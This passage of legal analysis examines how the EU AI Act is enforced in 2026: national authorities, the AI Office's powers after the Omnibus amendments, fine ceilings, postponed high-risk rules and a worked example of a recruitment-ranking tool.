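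The number for 2 August 2026 can only be estimated. Germany's upper house had cleared the country's implementing law by July, according to TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG*, and Poland's lower house had passed a law in June. If both laws took effect in time and no other country finished, the total was eleven, still under half of the member states.

Penalty laws are harder to count. Cullen International's *National implementation of the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they were also due by 2 August 2025. The company tracks them in 19 European countries but does not publish the results openly, and the Future of Life Institute counts only authorities. Article 99 sets the maximum fines but leaves each country to write the rules for imposing them. Without those rules, an authority can probably order a company to correct its system but not fine it. The number of countries that could impose fines in August 2026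 was therefore probably no higher than the number with authorities, and may have been lower.

### Ireland, Germany and Denmark

Ireland met the deadline by giving the job to 15 existing bodies, including the Central Bank, the media regulator Coimisiún na Meán and the Data Protection Commission. CADE Project's *EU AI Act enforcement gears up with 15 authorities named in Ireland* calls the country one of the first to be "fully ready" to enforce the Act. That is generous, because 15 authorities need coordination and the national AI Office meant to provide it had not yet opened in June 2026. It was expected to open by August, and until then the enterprise minister was the single point of contact.

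Germany chose the opposite model, a single supervisor. On 10 February 2026, six months after the deadline, the federal cabinet adopted a draft law to make the Bundesnetzagentur, which already regulates telecoms and energy networks, both the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority. TÜV-Verband, which represents testing and certification companies, welcomed this choice and asked the government to build up the agency's capacity quickly.

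Denmark is on the list of nine, but its supervision still has a gap. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (Stage Olsen, 2025), the country's digital minister presented a bill naming three market surveillance authorities: the Agency for Digital Government, the data protection authority and the court administration. The resulting law took effect on the deadline, but its purpose was to supervise the banned practices. According to a document from Folketinget, the Danish parliament, it covers only the parts of the AI Act that began to apply in February and August 2025. A second bill would have added the transparency duties, but it lapsed when Denmark held an election in March 2026.

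So when Article 50 began to apply, nobody in Denmark was responsible for enforcing it. B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported four days later that the ministry was still working on naming authorities and hoped to reintroduce the bill as soon as possible in the next parliamentary year. Andreas Holbak Espersen of the business group Dansk Industri pointed out that companies can't postpone their compliance until then and also need an authority to guide them.

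The Danish agency announced in September that it had completed its first inspections, which concerned prohibited practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). As of early December 2026, no national authority was known to have fined a company or ordered changes under the Act's other rules.

### Complaining when there is no authority

Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the AI Act can complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, even if they aren't personally affected. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but complainants have no right to a decision under the Act. They have stronger rights under EU data protection law, which lets them take a data protection authority to court if it ignores their complaint for three months.

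If a Danish company runs an advertisement containing an unlabelled deepfake in August 2026, it breaks Article 50(4), but a Danish viewer who sees it has no authority to complain to. Johan Busse, who chairs Denmark's Data Ethics Council, told B.T. that such a viewer has no real means of complaint. The AI Office can't step in when a country is late in appointing an authority, because the Office's powers over AI systems depend on who provides and uses them.

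The viewer still has some options:

- If the company that made the image generator failed to build in a machine-readable mark, and the AI Office supervises that company, the viewer can complain to the Office about the missing mark.
- If the deepfake shows a real person, that person can complain to the data protection authority about the use of their data.
- If the advertisement misleads consumers, the consumer authority may be able to act under other laws.

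None of these enforces the duty to label the deepfake. A court might enforce it if national law lets the viewer sue, but few people would pay for a lawsuit over a missing label.

An authority appointed later can still act on an ongoing breach, such as a chatbot that has never identified itself as AI. It would be much harder to fine a company for a breach that ended before the country had a penalty law, because penalties generally can't apply retroactively. The Commission can put pressure on a member state that has not named its authorities by opening infringement proceedings, but these don't help the person who complained.

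### What Article 75 gives to the AI Office

The Omnibus amended Article 75 to make the AI Office "exclusively competent" for two groups of AI systems. National authorities therefore cannot open their own cases against the companies the Office supervises in those two groups.

**Point (a)** covers systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider or from another company in the same undertaking, which roughly means the same corporate group. It has four exceptions:

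- systems related to products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices
- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply
- certain systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice.

**Point (b)** covers systems that are, or are built into, a very large online platform or search engine. The Commission designates these services under the Digital Services Act, generally because they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Point (b) applies even if the company did not develop the model, and the four exceptions do not apply to it. For example, if an AI lab sells a symptom checker that counts as a medical device, a national authority supervises it, but the AI Office supervises the same symptom checker if it is built into a very large platform.

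For both groups, the Office supervises the provider and any deployer in the same undertaking, but not other deployers.

The third exception is badly drafted. It covers systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions "insofar as" they fall under Article 74(6), but that paragraph is only about financial institutions. On a literal reading, no police system could qualify. It makes more sense to apply the condition only to financial institutions. Few police forces train their own general-purpose models, so a court may never have to decide this.

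### Four cases

| System | Who supervises its provider | Who supervises its deployer |
|---|---|---|
| A lab's chatbot, built on the lab's own model | AI Office | AI Office for the lab's own use; national authority for unrelated customers |
| A very large social network's own chatbot | AI Office | AI Office |
| A bank's assistant, built on another company's model | National authority | National authority |
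| A lab's chatbot, used by a hospital | AI Office | National authority |

If the lab's chatbot does not tell users that it is AI, or manipulates them in a banned way, the AI Office handles the case for the whole EU. People in Austria therefore have a supervisor for the biggest chatbots even if Austria has no national supervisor.

**The social network's chatbot** falls under point (b), even if it runs on a model from an unrelated company. If the network instead offers another company's chatbot under that company's name, the AI Office supervises the chatbot's provider. The network is at most a deployer unrelated to that provider, so national authorities supervise any duties it has as a deployer. Legislators probably didn't intend this split, since one purpose of point (b) was to let the Commission supervise platforms and their AI coherently.

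The Commission already supervises the network under the Digital Services Act. Recital 32 makes the network's risk assessments and audits under that law the starting point for examining its chatbot. But authorities need the company's consent to use information from a case under one law in a case under the other. The AI Office might therefore have to request documents about a harmful chatbot that the Commission's platform team already holds.

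**The bank's assistant** stays under national supervision because the bank is the provider but doesn't own the model. The responsible authority depends on what the assistant does. Under Article 74(6), the financial supervisor oversees a bank's high-risk systems that are directly connected with its financial services, such as one that decides who can borrow. An assistant that only explains how to block a lost card is not high-risk, so whichever authority the country has chosen for ordinary chatbots supervises it.

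If the bank trained its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would take over supervision of the lost-card assistant, which isn't high-risk and so doesn't fall under Article 74(6). The financial supervisor would keep supervising the system that assesses borrowers, because the third exception covers it.

**The hospital** is a deployer outside the lab's group, so a national authority supervises it. The same chatbot therefore has two supervisors. If the chatbot invents a source because of a design flaw, the AI Office handles any breach of the Act by the lab. The national authority handles a failure by the hospital to help its nurses understand the chatbot. If the hospital used the lab's model to build its own assistant under its own name, it would become a provider, and the national authority would supervise it in that role too.

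### Inspections, orders and commitments

Articles 75a to 75d give the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises and add rules on how to use those powers. The Office can ask for information by simple request or by decision. Unlike Article 91 on models, Article 75a states that a company need not answer a simple request, though any answer must be correct.

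The Office can also inspect a company's premises in the EU, copy its records, question its staff and seal rooms. It must first inform the authority of the member state where the company or its legal representative is based. If national law requires a judge's permission, the judge can check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive, but can't review whether it is necessary or ask to see the case file. If a company's offices are all in California, the Office can't inspect them in person, but it can inspect remotely and order access to the system.

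Articles 91 to 93, which cover models, give the AI Office no power to enter premises. The Office can therefore search a lab's Dublin premises to investigate its chatbot, but not to investigate the underlying model. If the search turned up evidence of a faulty model, the Office could probably use it, because Article 75a(8) allows its use for any purpose of the AI Act. The lab might object that the chatbot was a pretext, and recital 33 gives that objection some support, since it bars the Office from using one power to avoid the limits on another.

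A case against an AI system then takes these steps:

1. The Office decides to start an investigation, for which it needs reasonable grounds to suspect a breach, and notifies the company.
2. It sends the company its preliminary findings and explains which measures it is considering.
3. The company can respond, see the file on agreed terms and offer commitments, which the Office can make binding instead of finding a breach.
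4. If the Office finds a breach, it orders the company to comply within a reasonable period and can fine it.

The Office must publish decisions on breaches and commitments, including the company's name and any fine. It can also make a company that broke the rules pay the full cost of the investigation. Before the Office bans, restricts or recalls a system in a country, it must notify the authority responsible for that country's market.

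National authorities can't open these cases themselves, but they can ask the Office to do so. Under Article 75(2a), an authority that has good reason to suspect a breach sends a reasoned request through its country's single point of contact. Within four months, the Office must either say that it intends to act or explain why not. A country without an authority or contact point can't use this procedure.

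Giving one office sole charge of the largest chatbots avoids a situation where 27 countries could each reach a different conclusion about the same product. It also lets the people who examine a model examine the chatbot built on it. But if the Office is slow or has other priorities, no national authority can act in its place. Article 64 now requires "adequate resources" for the Office without overriding the EU's budget procedure, so it doesn't guarantee any particular number of staff.

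### Bodies that protect fundamental rights

Article 77 lets national bodies that enforce EU law on fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, obtain documents created under the AI Act if they need them for their work. These bodies can't impose fines under the Act. Member states had to name them by November 2024, and all 27 had done so by June 2026.

Under the Omnibus, the rights bodies now request those documents from the market surveillance authority, which must hand them over, or obtain them from the company, without undue delay. The rights bodies keep any power that other laws give them to ask companies directly.

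This should spare companies duplicate requests, but it makes the rights bodies depend on authorities that may not exist. In June 2026, Austria had 19 rights bodies on the Commission's list and Belgium had 20, but neither country had a market surveillance authority. If a Belgian equality body suspected that a local employer's software discriminated against older applicants, it would have to rely on its powers under other laws. The damage is limited for now because most of the documents such a body would want are required by the high-risk rules, which have been postponed.

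### The European Data Protection Supervisor

The European Data Protection Supervisor is the market surveillance authority for EU institutions, bodies and agencies. It can fine them up to €1.5 million for a banned practice and up to €750,000 for other breaches. For example, if the Commission's translators use an AI system, the Supervisor rather than the AI Office checks that use. This is sensible because the AI Office is itself part of the Commission.

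Recital 31 is worded more broadly than it needs to be. It excludes systems "used by" EU institutions from the AI Office's sole supervision. Taken literally, this would remove a popular chatbot from the Office's supervision as soon as one EU agency subscribed to it. A better reading is that the European Data Protection Supervisor checks the agency's use of the chatbot and the AI Office continues to supervise the chatbot's provider.

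### The AI Board

The European Artificial Intelligence Board is where national authorities coordinate their work. It can give advice and recommendations, but it can't investigate or fine companies.

ECO reports that the Board postponed its fifth meeting from 18 September to 24 October 2025 because of the delay in naming authorities. The agenda for its ninth meeting, on 17 September 2026, included enforcement priorities, recent AI incidents, cooperation on market surveillance and the new transparency duties. The Board has no cases of its own, and an agenda doesn't show what the national authorities are doing. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) therefore overstates the evidence when it compares this agenda to the plan of a regulator that already has a caseload.

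The Board's chair, Jean Carberry, took part in the second meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November, where companies and civil society groups heard about the AI Office's enforcement work (Uuk). The Forum elected two co-chairs, one from the companies and one from the civil society groups.

### Sandboxes

The Omnibus gave member states an extra year, until 2 August 2027, to open their regulatory sandboxes for supervised testing. Countries can share a sandbox. Lithuania has already launched pilots.

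The extra year is a problem for small companies. Authorities cannot fine a company under the AI Act if it follows its sandbox plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, so a sandbox is one of the few places where it can find out what an authority thinks without risking a penalty. Article 50 has applied since August 2026, but a start-up with doubts about it may have to wait another year for a sandbox.

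The AI Office may open its own sandbox, giving priority to start-ups and other smaller companies. But only systems under Article 75(1) qualify, meaning those built on a model from the same corporate group or integrated into a very large platform. A typical start-up builds its product on another company's model, so it would still need a national sandbox.

### How large the fines can be

Article 99 sets three maximum fines. Each is a percentage of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or a fixed amount.

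| Breach | Percentage | Fixed amount |
|---|---|---|
| Banned practices (Article 5) | 7% | €35 million |
| Other listed duties, including transparency (Article 50) | 3% | €15 million |
| Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information to authorities | 1% | €7.5 million |

The maximum fine for a large company is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small or medium-sized enterprise it is whichever is lower. An enterprise counts as small or medium-sized if it has fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

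The Omnibus added a rule for small mid-caps, which are companies too large to count as small or medium-sized enterprises but with fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. They get the lower maximum for the second and third rows of the table, but not for banned practices.

For example, a company with 600 staff and a turnover of €120 million might sell an image generator, fail to mark its images, and tell the authority that it does mark them. The maximum fine for the missing marks is the lower of €15 million and 3% of turnover, here €3.6 million. For the false answer, the maximum is 1% of turnover, or €1.2 million. If the generator also produces fake nudes in breach of Article 5, the higher figure applies, so the maximum is €35 million (29% of turnover) rather than €8.4 million (7%).

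| Company | Turnover | Banned practice | Missing marks | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small or medium-sized | €40 million | €2.8 million | €1.2 million | €0.4 million |
| Small mid-cap | €120 million | €35 million | €3.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Large | €2 billion | €140 million | €60 million | €20 million |

When a company grows just beyond the limits for a medium-sized enterprise, with a turnover slightly above €50 million, its maximum fine for a banned practice rises from about €3.5 million to €35 million. Recital 6 says the new category is meant to give growing companies a smooth transition, but there is no transition for the bans. Legislators may have been unwilling to soften the penalty for the worst breaches. The actual fine must still be proportionate, so a company of this size is unlikely to pay close to the maximum for a first offence.

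The same maximums apply whether a national authority or the AI Office imposes the fine. If the image company had trained its own general-purpose model, the Office would supervise it and could also impose daily penalties until the company complied. Article 75c caps these at 5% of "average daily income or worldwide annual turnover", per day. At 5% of annual turnover per day, the penalties would equal a full year's turnover after 20 days, so the sensible reading is 5% of average daily turnover. For this company that is about €16,000 a day.

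A public hospital may face none of these fines, because each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies.

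## What protects people from high-risk uses until December 2027

The Act's main rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet, so authorities can't enforce them. Until 2 December 2027, an employer that ranks job applicants with AI doesn't have to meet the Act's human oversight requirements, and the maker of the tool doesn't have to meet its risk management requirements. But several other provisions about high-risk systems are outside the postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, so they still apply from the Act's general date, 2 August 2026.

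### Provisions without a definition

| Provision | Subject | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| Articles 40 to 49 | Standards, conformity assessment, CE marking, registration | Mostly providers, partly the Commission |
| Article 71 | EU database of high-risk systems | The Commission |
| Article 72 | Monitoring a system after its release | Providers |
| Article 73 | Reporting serious incidents | Providers |
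| Article 86 | Explaining a decision based on a system's output | Deployers |

Article 6 determines which systems are high-risk, but it is in Section 1, which does not apply yet. It is therefore doubtful whether the provisions in the table can bind anyone.

These provisions can bind the Commission because it can build a database without knowing whether a particular product is high-risk. The Omnibus also amended Article 40 to require the Commission to request, "without undue delay", standards that help companies comply with the Act and product law together.

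The provisions that apply to companies can be read in two ways. On the first reading, they don't bind anyone yet, because a system is high-risk only if Article 6 classifies it that way, and Article 6 doesn't apply yet. Some of the provisions would also be pointless on their own. For example, the Act defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that a system meets the requirements in Section 2, and a provider can't sensibly demonstrate compliance with requirements that don't apply.

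Complying with Articles 73 and 86 doesn't require a conformity assessment. If a recruitment tool that had never been assessed rejected every applicant over 50, its maker could still report this as a serious incident under Article 73, and an employer could still explain what part the tool played in a rejection under Article 86.

On the second reading, these two articles and the registration duty already apply to companies. Article 113 sets a separate date for each provision, and the date for these has passed. Annex III, which lists the high-risk uses, is outside the postponed sections, so a company can check whether its product is listed. Article 4a, which allows the use of sensitive data to correct bias, already refers to providers of high-risk systems. According to recital 9, the article applies early so that these providers can prepare, which suggests that the legislators thought they could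 be identified before 2027.

The old wording of Article 113 gives this reading some further support. It postponed Article 6(1) "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation", as the deleted text in Osborne Clarke's mark-up shows. The new wording omits that phrase, so the legislators removed wording they could have used to postpone everything linked to classification.

I still think the first reading is better, mainly because Article 111(2) exempts operators of high-risk systems that were on the market before "the date of application of Chapter III", unless the design changes significantly from that date. If the date is 2 December 2027, operators of every recruitment tool now on sale are exempt for the time being, including from Articles 73 and 86. Recital 39 favours that date, although Chapter III has several dates and Section 5 has applied since August 2026. The recital refers to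 the date when the "relevant" provisions apply, which fits the postponed sections better. An authority would also struggle to justify a fine for breaching a duty when it is this uncertain whether the duty exists.

No court, authority or academic was known to have taken a position on the question by early December 2026. Law firms' summaries mostly fit the first reading. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* lists the bans, the literacy duty, the transparency duties and the rules on models as enforceable from 2 August 2026. It does not list incident reports or explanations. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* advises companies to check the date of each obligation instead of assuming a blanket postponement, but the date listed for Article 73, which covers incident reports, is August 2026.

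A rejected applicant who asks a court for an explanation under Article 86 could lead the court to settle the question. Incident reports are less likely to do so. The Commission consulted on draft guidance for them in September 2025 but had not published a final version when the Future of Privacy Forum wrote *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, after the Omnibus appeared in July 2026.

### The classification guidelines

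Article 6(5) is the only paragraph of Article 6 that the Omnibus did not delay. It requires the Commission to publish guidelines on classifying systems as high-risk, with examples of systems that are and aren't. Keeping its date makes sense because companies need to know whether the rules will cover them before they spend money on compliance.

The European Commission missed the 2 February 2026 deadline for its guidelines on classifying high-risk AI systems. It published a three-part draft on 19 May, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission extended the consultation deadline from 23 June to 23 July and said it would adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*. No final version was known by early December.

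Article 6(5) still sets a February 2026 deadline. The Future of Privacy Forum gives August 2027, apparently confusing this deadline with the one in recital 37 for separate guidelines on combining the AI Act with product-safety law.

The guidelines matter most for borderline cases. Under Article 6(3), a system with a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Software that converts CVs to a common format might qualify for this exemption, but an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

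A provider that relies on this exception must document why the system would otherwise be high-risk, which condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone (Data Protection Report, *Is my use case a high-risk AI system*, 2026). The provider must also register the system, a requirement the Commission had proposed abolishing. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, which summarises a joint analysis by several civil society groups, welcomes the decision to keep registration but criticises the legislators for reducing the information that providers must upload. The registration duty in Article 49(2) has the same date problem as the provisions in the table, because it applies but the exception it depends on does not.

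### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a software company releases a tool in October 2026 that reads CVs and scores each applicant from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain uses it on 400 applications and interviews the 40 people with the highest scores.

The tool is high-risk. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* reports that the draft guidelines classify ranking tools as high-risk if their scores are the primary input for a decision. A recruiter's formal choice of whom to invite makes little difference. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* notes that a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences which candidates advance. The exception in Article 6(3) does not apply either, because scoring people on their CVs is profiling.

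| | The software company | The supermarket chain |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Bans, such as the one on inferring applicants' emotions from video; literacy support for staff; a notice if the tool chats with applicants; marks on any text it generates, such as summaries of CVs | Bans; literacy support for recruiters |
| From 2 December 2027 | Risk management; checks of training data for bias; documentation and logging; instructions; a design that allows human oversight; accuracy and cybersecurity; conformity assessment and registration; monitoring and incident reports | Oversight by competent people; use according to the instructions; keeping logs; telling applicants about the system; explanations on request |

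If the tool produces only a score, the bans and the literacy duty are all that bind either company now.

Article 4a already lets the software company use sensitive data to test the tool for bias, though for now it doesn't have to test. The company could compare scores by ethnic origin if other data, including synthetic data, wouldn't reveal the bias. It can't pass the sensitive data on and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. AlgorithmWatch fears that such permissions will make highly sensitive data a normal part of AI development.

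### Data protection and equality law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, already applies to the supermarket chain. The chain needs a legal basis for processing the CVs and must tell applicants how it uses their data. It probably also has to assess the risks to applicants before it starts processing the CVs, because it systematically evaluates people to make important decisions about them.

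The GDPR also generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they significantly affect someone. Even where an exception applies, the person can usually ask for a human to review the decision. In the SCHUFA case on credit scores, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be such a decision if someone else "draws strongly" on it. If nobody at the chain opens the 360 lower-ranked applications, the chain will find it hard to argue that a person rejected them.

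An applicant rejected in this way can ask how the system reached its result. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the Court required an explanation that lets the person understand which of their data the company used and how. This right covers part of what Article 86 will offer. Article 86 should help most where a person made the decision but relied on AI, since the GDPR's rules on automated decisions may not apply to such decisions.

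EU equality law forbids discrimination in recruitment, including unintended discrimination, on grounds of sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and an employer's AI tool selects 30 of the men and 10 of the women for interview. That gives men a 15% chance of an interview and women a 5% chance. If a woman can show facts like these, the employer has to prove that it did not discriminate, for example by showing that the tool's criteria were necessary for the job.

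Those facts are hard to get, because she knows only that the chain rejected her. The Court of Justice held in 2012 that a rejected applicant has no right to learn whether the employer hired someone else, although an employer's refusal to disclose anything can count against it in court. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* warns employers that AI tools can create risks under employment law, but an employer that never compares its results by sex may not notice the risk, and applicants can't make that comparison themselves.

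These laws also put most of the responsibility on the chain, which may know little about how the tool works. The AI Act's high-risk rules will require the software company to check the tool for bias before selling it, and neither data protection nor equality law has a close equivalent.

Member states could fill part of this gap. Article 2(11) lets them keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and allows collective agreements to do the same. Because it refers to workers, it is less clear that it covers job applicants.

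### Tools that are already on the market

The second row of the table may never apply to this tool, because it came onto the market before 2 December 2027. Under Article 111(2), the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. The exemption covers deployers too, so Article 26 would not require the chain to have competent people oversee the tool.

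According to recital 39, the exemption depends on when the provider first placed that type and model of system on the market. The software company could therefore sell the tool to new customers in 2029 without certification, as long as the design stayed the same. It could also redesign the tool in November 2027 and keep the exemption, because only changes from December onwards count.

The Act doesn't define a significant change. It does define a "substantial modification", which is a similar idea, as an unplanned change that affects compliance with the requirements, or one that alters the system's purpose. "Unplanned" means that the provider did not foresee it in the first conformity assessment, which an exempt tool never had. The following answers are therefore only my estimates:

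| Change in 2028 | Significant? |
|---|---|
| New colours and faster loading | No |
| Monthly retraining on the latest hiring data | Unclear |
| Replacing the scoring method with a language model | Probably |
| A new function that selects employees for dismissal | Yes, because it has a new purpose |

Monthly retraining is the difficult case because, even if each update is tiny, after two years the tool could rank people quite differently from the version the company first sold.

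The rules are stricter for public authorities. If a city council uses the tool to recruit staff, both the council and the software company must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the tool does not change.

Read literally, Article 111(2) exempts older high-risk systems from the whole Act except Article 5, so an older chatbot that interviews applicants might not have to disclose that it is AI. The legislators can hardly have intended this, and recital 39 covers only the provisions for high-risk systems. The transparency and literacy duties therefore probably apply to older systems as well.

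### Does the delay lower protection?

In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the legislators say that their measures do not reduce the level of protection the AI Act "seek[s] to achieve". They do not set out the argument in full as it applies to the delay, but it would have to go roughly like this:

1. The level of protection means what the Act will require once it fully applies.
2. The Omnibus leaves those requirements largely intact.
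3. Without standards and authorities, the requirements would have achieved little in August 2026.
4. Other laws and the rest of the Act protect people in the meantime.

An applicant whom an AI tool wrongly rejects this autumn gains nothing from a requirement that starts in December 2027. AlgorithmWatch objects that the delay extends the period in which people lack the Act's safeguards on risk management and human oversight. The best reply is that the Omnibus took away nothing people already had, because those safeguards did not apply before August 2026 either. But it seems fairer to compare the delay with the law as adopted in 2024, under which people would have had the safeguards by now.

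The second premise is mostly true of the ranking tool, whose maker will face nearly the same requirements as before. It is less true of machinery. The Omnibus moved AI in machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the separate law on machinery, to apply by 2 August 2028. Recital 42 lists the provisions the Commission should carry over, but it omits Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties. AlgorithmWatch points out that AI in machines can monitor workers and set their pace, which a law about physical safety may not address.

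The third premise is well supported. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated 21 October 2026), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first harmonised standard, on quality management, only in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Most member states also lacked authorities in the summer. But a company can comply without a harmonised standard, and an employer doesn't need one to tell applicants that software is ranking them. The legislators could have kept that duty on its original date.

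There is a stronger case for delaying the human oversight requirement. A recruiter can supervise an AI tool properly only if its maker designed it for that and explained its limits, so it makes some sense for the duties of the maker and the company using the tool to start together.

The European Commission's web page *AI Act* says that existing legislation provides some protection but is "insufficient" for the specific challenges of AI. It gives hiring as an example of a decision whose fairness may be hard to check. This casts doubt on the fourth premise, though the premise is still true if it means that people have some protection. Read that way, it supports the conclusion that the delay lowers protection by less than critics fear, but not that the delay doesn't lower it at all.

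A more serious objection is that, under Article 111(2), the loss of protection may last long after December 2027 for some systems. By moving the original cut-off of 2 August 2026, the legislators exempted another 16 months of new systems under Annex III and two years of new systems under Annex I. They also gave companies a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them.

The best defence of the exemption is that the original Act had the same kind, and that a provider can't reasonably be expected to redesign a product each time the law changes. Many software products will also lose the exemption quickly because companies update them often, and large customers may insist on a compliant tool anyway. I find this fairly convincing for recruitment software, but less so for products that stay on sale unchanged for years, such as a safety component for a lift.

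### Is the Act still too heavy?

Other critics think the legislators did too little to simplify the Act. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the high-risk rules are badly designed and that delaying them doesn't fix this. The same standards are supposed to work in healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that suits one field may mean little in another. Too few bodies can certify a product under several laws at once. A start-up that doesn't know in 2026 which assessments it needs may still not know in 2027. Raposo adds that this uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers, and so doesn't protect fundamental rights well either.

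The Omnibus changed some of the Act's rules as well as their dates. Small mid-caps, like smaller companies, can use simplified technical documentation, and certification bodies can in some cases submit a single application under several laws. The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency in a product doesn't count unless its failure would endanger someone. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product laws already give equal protection, so that companies don't have to meet the same requirement twice.

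Some of Raposo's complaints also don't apply to the ranking tool. A shortage of certification bodies doesn't affect it, because its maker can assess its conformity without one. The maker will still need a standard for things like risk management, or will have to work out its own way to comply.

Raposo's doubts about timing are harder to answer. In recital 40, the legislators call on the Commission to have standards and other support ready in time to avoid further delays. If this support isn't ready, the rules will still apply from December 2027 unless Parliament and the Council postpone them again.
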